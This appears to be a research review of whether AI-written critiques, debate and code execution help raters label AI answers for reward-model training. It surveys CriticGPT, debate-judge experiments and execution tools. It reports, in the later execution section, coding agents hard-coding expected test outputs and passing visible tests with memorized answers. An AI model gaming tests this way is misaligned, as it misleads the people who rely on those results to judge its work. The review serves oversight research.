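Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a comment takes 2 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 3. A comment that would save 20 minutes is then worth showing when it has more than a 22% chance of being right. One that would save only 4 minutes needs more than a 71% chance. This is a good reason to drop quibbles and keep uncertain claims about serious flaws.

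Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower coverage because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks during training, they chose instead to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Relabeling resembles both settings, because a person has to check every claim but a missed flaw will affect the reward model. A developer who uses a commercial code reviewer for relabeling should therefore probably set it to report more findings than it does by default, and then measure how many false ones the raters accept.

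### People, critics and teams

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with raters from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. The raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically took about 50 minutes to review an answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these raters did. When raters compared critiques of the same program, they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the raters did poorly most importantly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know the programming library involved and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers add that some people could surely beat the models.

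In the team condition, raters started with CriticGPT's critique in their text box. The researchers called a critique comprehensive if it covered every clear and severe problem. Raters with CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques far more often than raters working alone, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. They also made more false or trivial claims than raters working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT alone.

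For a developer who already employs raters, the relevant comparison is with unassisted raters, and the gain over them was large. Compared with the critic alone, adding raters mainly removed false or trivial claims. A critic can also make fewer of these claims by writing less, but then it misses more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore compared the team of raters and critic with the critic alone at several critique lengths, and found that the team made fewer false or trivial claims at similar coverage.

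Raters deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own, which fits this pattern. Deleting a comment can remove a false alarm, but the rater and critic together can catch more errors than the critic alone only if the rater adds something.

Raters may be finding bugs themselves even when the rater and critic together catch no more than the critic alone. Suppose the critic catches 75% of bugs, and a person working alone catches 30%, both of the bugs the critic catches and of those it misses. If the person accepts 90% of the critic's true claims and still finds 30% of the bugs it missed, the team catches 0.675 + 0.075 = 75%, the same as the critic. The bugs the person finds exactly offset the true claims the person wrongly deletes. The remedy would be to help raters check claims before deleting them, perhaps by letting them run the code the critic objected to.

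Raters did not clearly prefer critiques by a human-AI team to those by the AI critic alone. On bugs that nobody had planted, they preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's in 60.4% of comparisons, and the AI critic's to an unassisted person's in 62.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

The experiment also gives no estimate of $h$, the share of sound answers on which the critic raises a false alarm, or of how often raters believe such alarms, though both matter for relabeling. Every program in these comparisons had a known bug, so a false alarm only added a wrong claim about code that deserved a low rating anyway. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that the CriticGPT study reports preferences and comparisons between critiques. The 2026 paper's own tests of automated auditing give the false-positive rate beside the share of flaws found, which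 is more useful for predicting how a critic would affect a batch of sound and flawed answers.

### Why planted bugs may mislead

The natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues tested were mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had reported. They were easier for people to catch than the planted bugs, and less severe on average.

Relabeling is meant to catch bugs that the model made naturally and that raters overlooked, and neither sample represents these bugs well.

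CriticGPT did better than people in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs, but in 63% on natural ones. Some of the drop may be because people had already found the natural bugs, so these were the kind that people are good at finding. But CriticGPT had also learned, before the researchers added the search procedure, to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The search helped it cover more bugs in both samples, apparently because longer critiques are more likely to mention a given problem. CriticGPT also found problems in answers that earlier raters had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code, so its skill carried over to some extent.

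A critic's score can depend almost entirely on which bugs the researchers plant. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run, including a mistake in the leap-year rule and a loop that ended one step off. A second set of five programs broke industry-specific conventions. One divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days when the convention called for the actual number of days. Detection on this set ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. The code was well written and did what it appeared to do, so a critic that wasn't told the convention had no sign of an error. Testing critics only on the textbook bugs would make them look nearly perfect.

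Planted errors can also leave traces that give them away. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters examined 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the flow of the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A critic or a rater might notice the awkward wording without understanding the contradiction. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training models to tell edited programs from originals. Small models struggled, so the planted bugs at least had no obvious giveaway. The researchers suggest training a model to plant bugs in future, since its bugs might look more like models' own mistakes.

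### Later tests with people

Tufano and colleagues report the clearest negative result. In their study, professional developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. Those reviews already included 42% of the issues on average, and the developers who started from them found barely any others.

We can use the simple model above to estimate how much the developers stopped finding for themselves. If people find half of the issues unaided, help makes no difference when the share of those issues that they now miss ($l$) equals the share of the other issues that the critic mentions and they accept ($ra$). If ChatGPT's reviews mentioned only 20% of the issues that the developers would have missed, and the developers accepted 90% of those, they must have missed about 18% of the issues they would have found alone. This loss must have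 been larger if the reviews mentioned more new issues.

However, the experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from roughly halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them. Many of the planted issues were problems with documentation or structure, such as duplicated code, rather than bugs that produce wrong results.

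The extra issues that developers reported with ChatGPT's help tended to be less severe. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found alone averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's were longer and took just as much time. When developers instead started from a list of every planted issue, they usually reported all of them. So developers would accept a good critique, and the weakness of ChatGPT's reviews was a large part of the problem. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after developers have submitted their own comments, which would preserve what they find by themselves.

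The CriticGPT study makes this result less surprising. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the people it assisted, so they gained a lot by starting from its list. In the later experiment, however, ChatGPT's reviews mentioned a smaller share of the planted issues than developers typically found alone. A critic weaker than the rater can still help, as one did on summaries in 2022, but only if the rater keeps looking for errors the critic missed.

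In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with backgrounds in elite mathematics competitions graded more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at spotting errors.

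Dekoninck and colleagues worried that the summaries might bias the judges, so they compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. But if the judges had begun to catch many more of the errors o4-mini pointed out, their agreement with it should probably have risen, so the test does not support the improvement the judges reported. The study also had no control group that graded the same proofs without summaries.

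Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, then $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$, which gives an error rate of 5%. Most of the disagreements occurred because one judge missed an error. The true rate could be higher if both judges often missed the same errors, for instance because both had read the same incomplete summary.

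*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. Its 32 participants, most of them full-time raters, worked on multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most of them. In one condition they saw two AI answers to each question, and in another they also saw two AI critiques of those answers.

| Questions and AI model | Correct with answers only | Correct with answers and critiques |
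|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 59.4% | 67.2% |

With 64 questions in each set, these gains amount to two, one and five more correct answers, and only the last is large enough to be interesting. Having the AI also critique the critiques lowered accuracy in all three cases. The study recorded participants' final choices but not which errors they noticed, so we can't tell whether the critiques worked by exposing flaws.

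Recchia and colleagues also tested two simple ways of helping people judge an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage for either. They stress that this result applies only to the procedures and tasks they tried.

OpenAI's newer code reviewer has by far the most users, but it has not had a controlled test of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues reported that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments within the company. On proposed changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%. These rates are respectable for a tool that people are free to ignore, but they don't measure how many of the problems the programmers would have found anyway, and a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion just to get the change approved. The researchers also measured the share of bugs that the reviewer caught, but they used only problems that people had already confirmed,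 which again excludes the errors that people overlook.

### What newer critics find on their own

Newer critics are much better at finding planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest systems, including setups built on GPT-5.5 and Claude, caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors. But two open-weight models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in their own field.

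When the newer critics correctly reject a short buggy program, their explanations also usually identify the actual bug. In Farrag's tests of AI reviewers, the explanations for these correct rejections identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time. That should help raters, who can check a specific claim much more easily than a verdict without an explanation. It also makes raters less likely to reject a flawed answer for an irrelevant reason.

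These figures suggest that a current critic would help raters more than the 2022 and 2024 critics did, but we cannot infer from them how much more. They cover all planted errors, including those a rater would have spotted unaided, so they cannot be used as an estimate of $r$. Raters may also have improved, if they now use AI tools in their ordinary work.

A back-and-forth between the critic and the answer's author might expose more than a single critique. McAleese and colleagues listed this among the limits of their method. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested AI judges on code and logic problems. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the judges' performance. If people respond the same way, a single critique gives raters most of the help a debate could offer during labeling.

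Using several critics may widen coverage better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Raters who saw the combined list would also see every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

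All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, most of the extra flaws that raters reported were omissions. This may be because a critic of a summary can compare it with the full text, whereas a critic of a research paper has no such reference for what the paper should contain. For answers with no source text, developers could try giving the critic a checklist of required content, such as a study's sample size and exclusion criteria.

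## Do the extra findings produce more accurate labels?

Critiques help raters find flaws, but the evidence that they make labels more accurate is much weaker. Both OpenAI teams tried to measure accuracy directly, and neither found a significant gain from AI-written critiques. A 2026 experiment found large gains, but it used AI models as judges instead of people.

A rater who notices a new flaw may still give the same label. In a comparison, the flaw changes the choice only if it outweighs everything else that separates the two answers. If a rater would score one answer 6 and the other 4, a flaw that lowers the better answer's score by one point doesn't change the choice, but one that lowers it by three points does. Across many raters, smaller flaws still change some choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a flaw narrows the gap in scores from 1 to 0.5, the share of raters who prefer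 the higher-scoring answer falls from 73% to 62%.

The critic may also find flaws in both answers, and their effects on the comparison then partly cancel out. The critic can also make the comparison worse. Suppose both answers contain an equally serious hidden flaw, and the critic has an independent 50% chance of finding each. Half the time it finds exactly one, and the rater then prefers the answer whose flaw stayed hidden. If the critic finds invented citations more easily than wrong dates, the new labels will tend to favor answers with wrong dates.

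In one example from the sample ratings that Saunders and colleagues published, a writer produced an honest summary of the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan and a misleading copy that differed in one false detail. Without critiques, raters gave the honest summary 4 out of 7 and the misleading one 5. With critiques, a rater found the false detail and called it a major error, but both summaries received a 5. The honest summary also had mistakes, which its assisted rater reported. In another case, a rater with critiques marked the planted error as critical and still gave the summary 7 out of 7, perhaps by accident. A different person gave each rating, so these cases only illustrate the problem.

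### Tests of accuracy with people

Saunders and colleagues first planned to test critiques on comparison tasks. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct label, then checked whether critiques helped a single rater match it. Human-written critiques produced a significant improvement, while model-written ones produced a small improvement within the margin of error. The researchers switched to asking raters to list flaws because the comparison design needed far more labeling to detect any effect.

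The result for human-written critiques suggests that good enough critiques can improve comparisons. But a panel of unassisted people is a poor standard for subtle errors. If each person has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority of a five-person panel will notice it only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. An assisted rater who spots the flaw will therefore usually disagree with the panel. Adding raters mainly removes random errors, so the test could show whether critiques made raters more careful, but not whether the critiques exposed errors that most people miss.

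McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using programs that a computer could test. They collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run the code. Showing them an AI critique of each solution made no significant difference.

The researchers suspected that the critic had failed to spot the bugs. To find pairs that were hard for people, they had to generate many solutions to each problem, but they generated only one critique per solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure that later improved CriticGPT. A stronger critic might well have helped, especially since raters' accuracy fell steeply on the harder problems, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Still, critiques helped raters from the same pool a lot when they were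 listing bugs in ordinary code, so a gain on that task does not guarantee better choices on a harder one.

Newer models also have trouble with comparisons. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared two proposals for machine-learning research that differed by one planted flaw. They missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They also favored specific and conventional designs even when those features contained the flaw. Real proposals should be harder to judge, because they may have several weaknesses that interact and no nearly identical alternative to draw attention to them.

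### Rechecking "flawless" answers

The closest thing to a relabeling experiment with people used ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues took a large set of answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and had CriticGPT write a critique of each. Whenever the critique claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

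The critiques may account for only part of the fourfold difference. Reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. The size of this effect depends on the share of answers CriticGPT flagged, which the paper does not report. Suppose it flagged a quarter of them, including every answer that an unassisted second rater would have marked down. Unassisted raters would then have marked down 6 of every 25 flagged answers, or 24%, and the selection of answers would explain the entire difference. If CriticGPT flagged every answer, selection would explain none of it.

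Other work suggests that choosing the right items to check can make a large difference. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions about medical images and got about 30% of them wrong. People could then check and correct about 30% of its answers. A random selection contained 85 errors, while a selection based on GPT-4o's criticism of its own answers contained 160. For the same amount of human work, final accuracy was 78.9% with the random selection and 86.9% with the model's selection.

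This effect is useful to a developer with a limited budget. But if most of the benefit comes from choosing the answers, the developer could use the critic to choose them and then hide its critiques from the raters, so that false claims wouldn't mislead them.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure to recheck labels in four datasets about whether a text was consistent with its source. A group of AI models labeled the same examples, and two of the researchers reviewed every case in which the models disagreed with the original label. The researchers saw these examples in shuffled order, without either label. Depending on the dataset, 28–62% of the disputed original labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of those labels were wrong. These labels were simpler than ratings of ChatGPT's answers, but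 the results show that carefully selecting which labels to recheck can produce correction rates well above 24% without showing anyone a critique.

The correction rate also varies widely between datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and asked people to check them. On average, people judged 51% of the checked labels wrong, but the figure ranged from 15% to 90% depending on the dataset.

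Another possible explanation for the 24% is that some reviewers, knowing an AI had found fault with the answer, accepted a false or exaggerated claim. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labeled quotes with or without suggestions from GPT-4. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, the share of quotes on which all five people agreed rose from 8% to 38%. The suggestions clearly influenced the labels, but the task was subjective, so we can't say whether the labels improved.

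### How to separate the effects

Let $U$ be the share of answers that raters mark down without a critique, and $C$ the share they mark down with one. The difference that McAleese and colleagues found has two parts:

$$C_{\text{flagged}} - U_{\text{all}} = (U_{\text{flagged}} - U_{\text{all}}) + (C_{\text{flagged}} - U_{\text{flagged}})$$

The left side is 24% − 6%, or 18 percentage points. The first term on the right is the effect of choosing flagged answers, and the second is the effect of showing the critique. The missing number is $U_{\text{flagged}}$, the share of flagged answers that raters would mark down on their own. If it were 15%, each term would be 9 points.

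A developer could measure the effect of critiques by randomly assigning flagged answers to raters with and without them. Adding some unflagged answers would keep raters from assuming that every answer has a problem. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) used such a mix with an AI model as the reviewer. The model rechecked 180 suspicious labels and 60 others, and was not shown the scores used to identify the suspicious ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also included control items when a person reviewed labels that AI judges had disputed.

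Random assignment alone doesn't separate how much the findings help raters catch real flaws from how much they persuade raters to reject sound answers. To measure each effect, the developer needs to know which answers are flawed, from tests or careful expert review, and can then count the extra rejections among flawed and sound answers separately. The developer could measure persuasion more precisely by attaching a few deliberately false critiques to answers known to be sound.

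McAleese and colleagues reviewed only answers that had received the top rating, so the ratings could fall but not rise. This process would never correct a rater's mistaken rejection of a sound answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, unassisted raters approved 140 flawed answers and rejected 40 sound ones. Suppose the developer sends only the 900 approved answers back, and raters change a label only when they accept one of the critic's claims.

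| | Before the second review | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers approved | 140 | 84 |
| Sound answers rejected | 40 | 86 |
| Correct labels, of 1,000 | 820 | 830 |

At the same rates as before, raters correct 56 labels but wrongly reject an additional 46 sound answers. Almost half of these changes are therefore mistakes, even though raters mark down 34% of the answers the critic flags, which looks even better than the 24% in the real experiment.

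A developer who wants to correct errors in both directions should therefore review some rejected answers too, with an assistant that is free to argue in their favor. The developer could also choose comparisons on which the reward model seems unreliable, whichever answer it prefers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a relabeling system that looks for comparisons similar to those on which the reward model is wrong or unsure. The system uses labels verified by people to decide when the reward model is wrong, so it is unlikely to seek out errors that those people also missed.

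### AI judges with and without a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a much more controlled test of label accuracy. Every judge was an AI model, so the results show how critiques can improve labels but not how much they would help people. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, mentioned above, describes the same experiment.

A stronger model, the proposer, answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the debate condition, the proposer defended its answer and a critic, another copy of the stronger model, said whether it agreed and why. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge read the proposer's defense but no critique. Hidden tests determined the correct labels for the programming problems, and exact solutions determined them for the puzzles.

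The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. For incorrect answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{2R + S + M}$$

where $R$ is the number of incorrect answers that the judge rejects, $S$ the number of correct answers that it rejects, and $M$ the number of incorrect answers that it approves. The score for correct answers swaps the roles of the two classes, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

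| Stronger model / judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy | Wrong labels, answer alone → with critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 21.7% → 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 24.2% → 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 37.0% → 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 16.7% → 18.0% |
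| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 25.1% → 22.6% |

The last column is closer to relabeling, since raters normally see an answer without an argument defending it. In the first three pairs, one critic message removed about half of the wrong labels or more. In the other two, the macro-F1 gain was too small to distinguish from zero in either comparison. Giving the judge more to read did not have the same effect on its own. When Elasky and colleagues added a second model that defended its own answer, labels did not improve significantly for one code pair and got worse for another.

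In the three successful pairs, debate reduced approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points of all labels compared with consultancy, while the share of correct answers rejected barely changed. Approving wrong answers is the error that matters most when a developer is trying to stop rewarding an exploit. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so it could also help correct answers get approved. Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers when it judged alone. The critic's first message raised Opus 4.5's approval rate by 33 points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

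### When the critic helped

The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

In all five pairs, including the two unsuccessful ones, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not ensure success. The critic classified answers better than the judge alone in the three successful pairs, but not in the other two. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. This resembles the CriticGPT result, in which raters with the critic wrote comprehensive critiques no more often than the critic alone.

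The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning to see how often they did their own checking. In the successful pairs, judges did so in at least 97% of correct verdicts after reading the critic's first message. With the gpt-oss pair, that share fell from 67% when the judge saw only the answer to 16% when it also saw the critic's message. With the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 61% to 25%. The judges in these two pairs mostly summarized the critic's claim instead of testing it.

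One programming problem shows how a checkable claim can change a label. The program had to build a tree, a structure in which every node except the top one hangs from another node. Each node's branch consists of that node and all the nodes below it, and the sizes of all the branches had to add up to a given total, $s$. The program treated a request as impossible only when $s$ was smaller than the number of nodes, $n$. But the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the top one, giving one branch of size $n$ and $n-1$ branches of size 1.

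Without the critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples and one very simple case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried a new case with $n=3$ and $s=3$. The smallest possible total was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the request was impossible, but the program's check allowed it. The judge correctly rejected the program.

In a failed case from the gpt-oss pair, the program printed 4 when the input $n$ was 0, although the right answer was 1. The critic flagged this input but wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The judge could have found the bug by tracing three short lines of code. Instead, it approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a nonexistent special rule that made the program print 1 for $n=0$.

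The researchers could not tell which condition mattered more, because they had only five pairs, and both conditions held in the successful pairs and failed in the others. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing for both on a small set of answers with known labels before using a critic. In relabeling, that would mean comparing the critic's verdicts with those of unassisted raters, then watching whether raters check the critic's claims. The first condition probably failed in the competition-code test by McAleese and colleagues, because they believed the critic had missed the bugs.

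The gain also depended on how well the judge did alone. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 66% with only the answer and 85% with the critic's first message. The original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer and to look for a failing input. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the score without a critic rose to 75%. When they kept the instructions but used the stronger Qwen model as the judge, it rose to 80%. The score with the critic stayed at 85% in both cases, so the critic's contribution fell from 18.5 points to 10.1 with the instructions removed and 4.6 with the stronger judge.

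The instructions to be suspicious seem to have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, it rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had defended, for an error that one of its lines explicitly prevented. Telling human raters to look harder for flaws could have a similar effect, so the unassisted group in a relabeling experiment needs sensible instructions too. Otherwise, the critic may appear useful mainly because the raters without it did badly.

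## What do execution results and automated checks add?

Running the code in an answer shows a rater what it does on a particular input, so the rater doesn't have to work this out by reading. In the failed gpt-oss case described above, running the program would have exposed the judge's mistake at once. Other automated checks can similarly search for a cited paper or redo a calculation.

### A bug that ordinary tests miss

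One example in the CriticGPT paper by McAleese and colleagues shows how critiques and execution can work together. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. Its check, slightly simplified, was:

```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
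```

The first line expands the path to its full form and resolves steps such as `..`, so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd`. The second line only checks whether the result begins with the characters `/safedir`.

| Path | What should happen | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Allow | Allows |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuses |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Refuse | Refuses |
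| `/safedir2/x` | Refuse | Allows |
| `/safedir/link`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | Refuse | Allows |

A careful rater might try the first three paths, see the right result each time and approve the function. But `/safedir2` is a different directory whose name starts with the same characters, so the function lets users read the files there.

CriticGPT generated a warning that users could get around the check with links or similarly named directories. A rater can test the part about similar names by creating `/safedir2`, putting a harmless file called `x` in it and calling the function on that file. The warning is correct if the function returns the file and wrong, at least for this path, if it raises the access error. The rater has to create the file first because a missing file also causes an error, which is easy to mistake for the access error.

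The rater can test the suggested repair in the same way. CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which finds the longest directory path that two paths share. For `/safedir2/x` and `/safedir`, that is `/`, so the repaired function would refuse access. But the path `/safedir/link` is inside `/safedir`, so the repaired function would still open the link and expose the file outside. To fix this, the function has to find out where the link leads before it compares the paths.

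Running the code can also expose problems that the critic didn't mention. Python has no built-in error called `FileAccessError`, and the part of the program printed in the paper doesn't define one. If the omitted lines don't define it either, the function would still block `/etc/passwd`, but with an error about an undefined name.

Raters generally don't have to trust a claim that they can test by running code. In the simple model above, this raises $a$, the chance that they accept a true claim, and lowers $b$, the chance that they accept a false alarm. If raters can settle half of the critic's claims this way and judge the rest as before, $a$ rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and $b$ falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Of the 1,000 answers in the example, raters now catch 120 flaws instead of 113 and wrongly reject 63 sound answers instead of 86, which gives 857 correct labels instead of 827. Most of the gain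 comes from false alarms that raters no longer believe. Running code doesn't change $r$, because raters can't test a claim that the critic never made.

### What a passed test leaves open

A failed test can prove a program wrong, but a passed test shows only that it works on one input. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, three randomly chosen tests miss it 97% of the time, and a rater would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The few simple tests that raters wrote for Wen and colleagues would rarely find such a bug. A critic that identifies a suspicious input can therefore help a rater more than many extra tests.

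A rater also can't learn from a test what the user wanted. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of a function that should recognize sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore, where it's unclear whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. The benchmark's reference solution rejects it, but many people would read the request as allowing it. Running a program shows which reading it follows, but a person still has to decide whether that reading is right.

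Their system, TiCoder, asks the user about such cases. It generates several programs and tests, then asks whether a test matches what the user meant. It ranks tests higher the more evenly they split the programs into passing and failing groups, scoring each test by dividing the smaller group by the larger. With ten programs, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, while a test that only one fails scores 0.11. For relabeling, a developer could run both answers in a comparison on many inputs and show the rater the inputs on which the outputs differ. This would save time, but it would hide any bug that both answers share.

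Sometimes the tests are wrong. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. They classed nine as ambiguous because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. On those nine, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded the expected outputs four times, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice. On the other 145, the counts were one, three and zero, respectively. A rater who trusted the tests on the ambiguous problems could approve hard-coded answers and reject valid ones.

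Even correct tests become less informative when the model can see them and revise its program until it passes. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents worked on 30 large tasks, up to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features. For instance, a database might correctly join two tables and group results but fail on a query that does both.

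The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" looked up memorized answers to the test inputs.

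Zhao and colleagues treat every such gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. That seems too broad, since an honest programmer can also leave bugs where features interact. Whatever the cause, a rater who saw only the visible results would greatly overrate the programs.

Tests also miss much of what people care about in code, such as whether it is easy to read and change. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people compare two AI-written programs after running them. Voters can also rate aspects such as efficiency, maintainability and interface design. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed these votes and found near-ties in 27 of 66 pairs of models. It attributes the near-ties to human preferences that depend partly on qualities execution doesn't capture. This is plausible, but some of the models may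 have been about equally good.

### Evidence from people

No published experiment seems to have compared human raters' labels with and without execution results. Zhuo and colleagues analyzed only votes from sessions where the code had run. The raters who listed bugs for McAleese and colleagues could run the code, while those who compared competition programs could not, but the two tasks were too different to isolate the effect of running it. The gains from CriticGPT on the bug-listing task do show that critiques can help people who can already run the code.

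In the closest experiment, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 participants, mostly students, two tasks with five AI-written suggestions each and ten minutes per task. Everyone could run the code. For eight participants, the editor also showed the program's values beside each line and updated them after every edit.

Six times, a participant in the group without the automatic display accepted a wrong program or ran out of time before finishing the checks. This never happened in the group with the display, but with so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task).

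In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. Three participants accepted a program that ignored the tie rule. One of them never ran it. The other two each tested a single suggestion on the input provided and didn't notice that the input contained a tie. One of these two also relied on a false comment in the code that ties were settled alphabetically. Being able to run code helps little if people don't run it or don't know what to look for. Developers could therefore run the code in advance and mark the results that bear on the critic's claims.

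Fakhoury and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a study of 15 programmers. Participants who answered questions about generated tests were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. But the tool, TiCoder, also uses the answers to remove programs that fail the approved tests, so some of the benefit may have come from having fewer bad programs to judge.

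### AI annotators with tools

Researchers have run larger tests with AI models in place of human raters. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI annotators three tools for comparing answers. The system checked factual text by splitting each answer into separate claims and searching the web for each one. It checked code with OpenAI's code interpreter, which could run the program and write extra tests, and used the same interpreter to check calculations in mathematics. A model chose the tools, and a final model call compared the answers using the results. If no tool seemed useful, the system used an ordinary AI annotator instead.

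The researchers built three sets of pairs in which they knew the better answer:

- **Code:** 310 competition problems, each with a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4.
- **Long factual answers:** pairs written by GPT-4o mini, with errors that the researchers planted in one answer.
- **Mathematics:** 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, each with its wrong answer and the correct one.

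The table shows how often the annotators chose the better answer. Guessing would score 50%. ArenaHard is a popular setup whose long instructions tell the model to write its own answer before judging.

| Answers | Annotator | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short instructions | 31% | 71% |
| Code | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual | GPT-4o, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
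| Long factual | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |

The gains on code are large, but the starting point was unusually low. Without tools, the annotators tended to prefer GPT-4's wrong programs, possibly because the style was familiar, and so did worse than guessing. Part of the improvement therefore came from overcoming this bias. On factual answers, better instructions helped GPT-4o almost as much as web search did.

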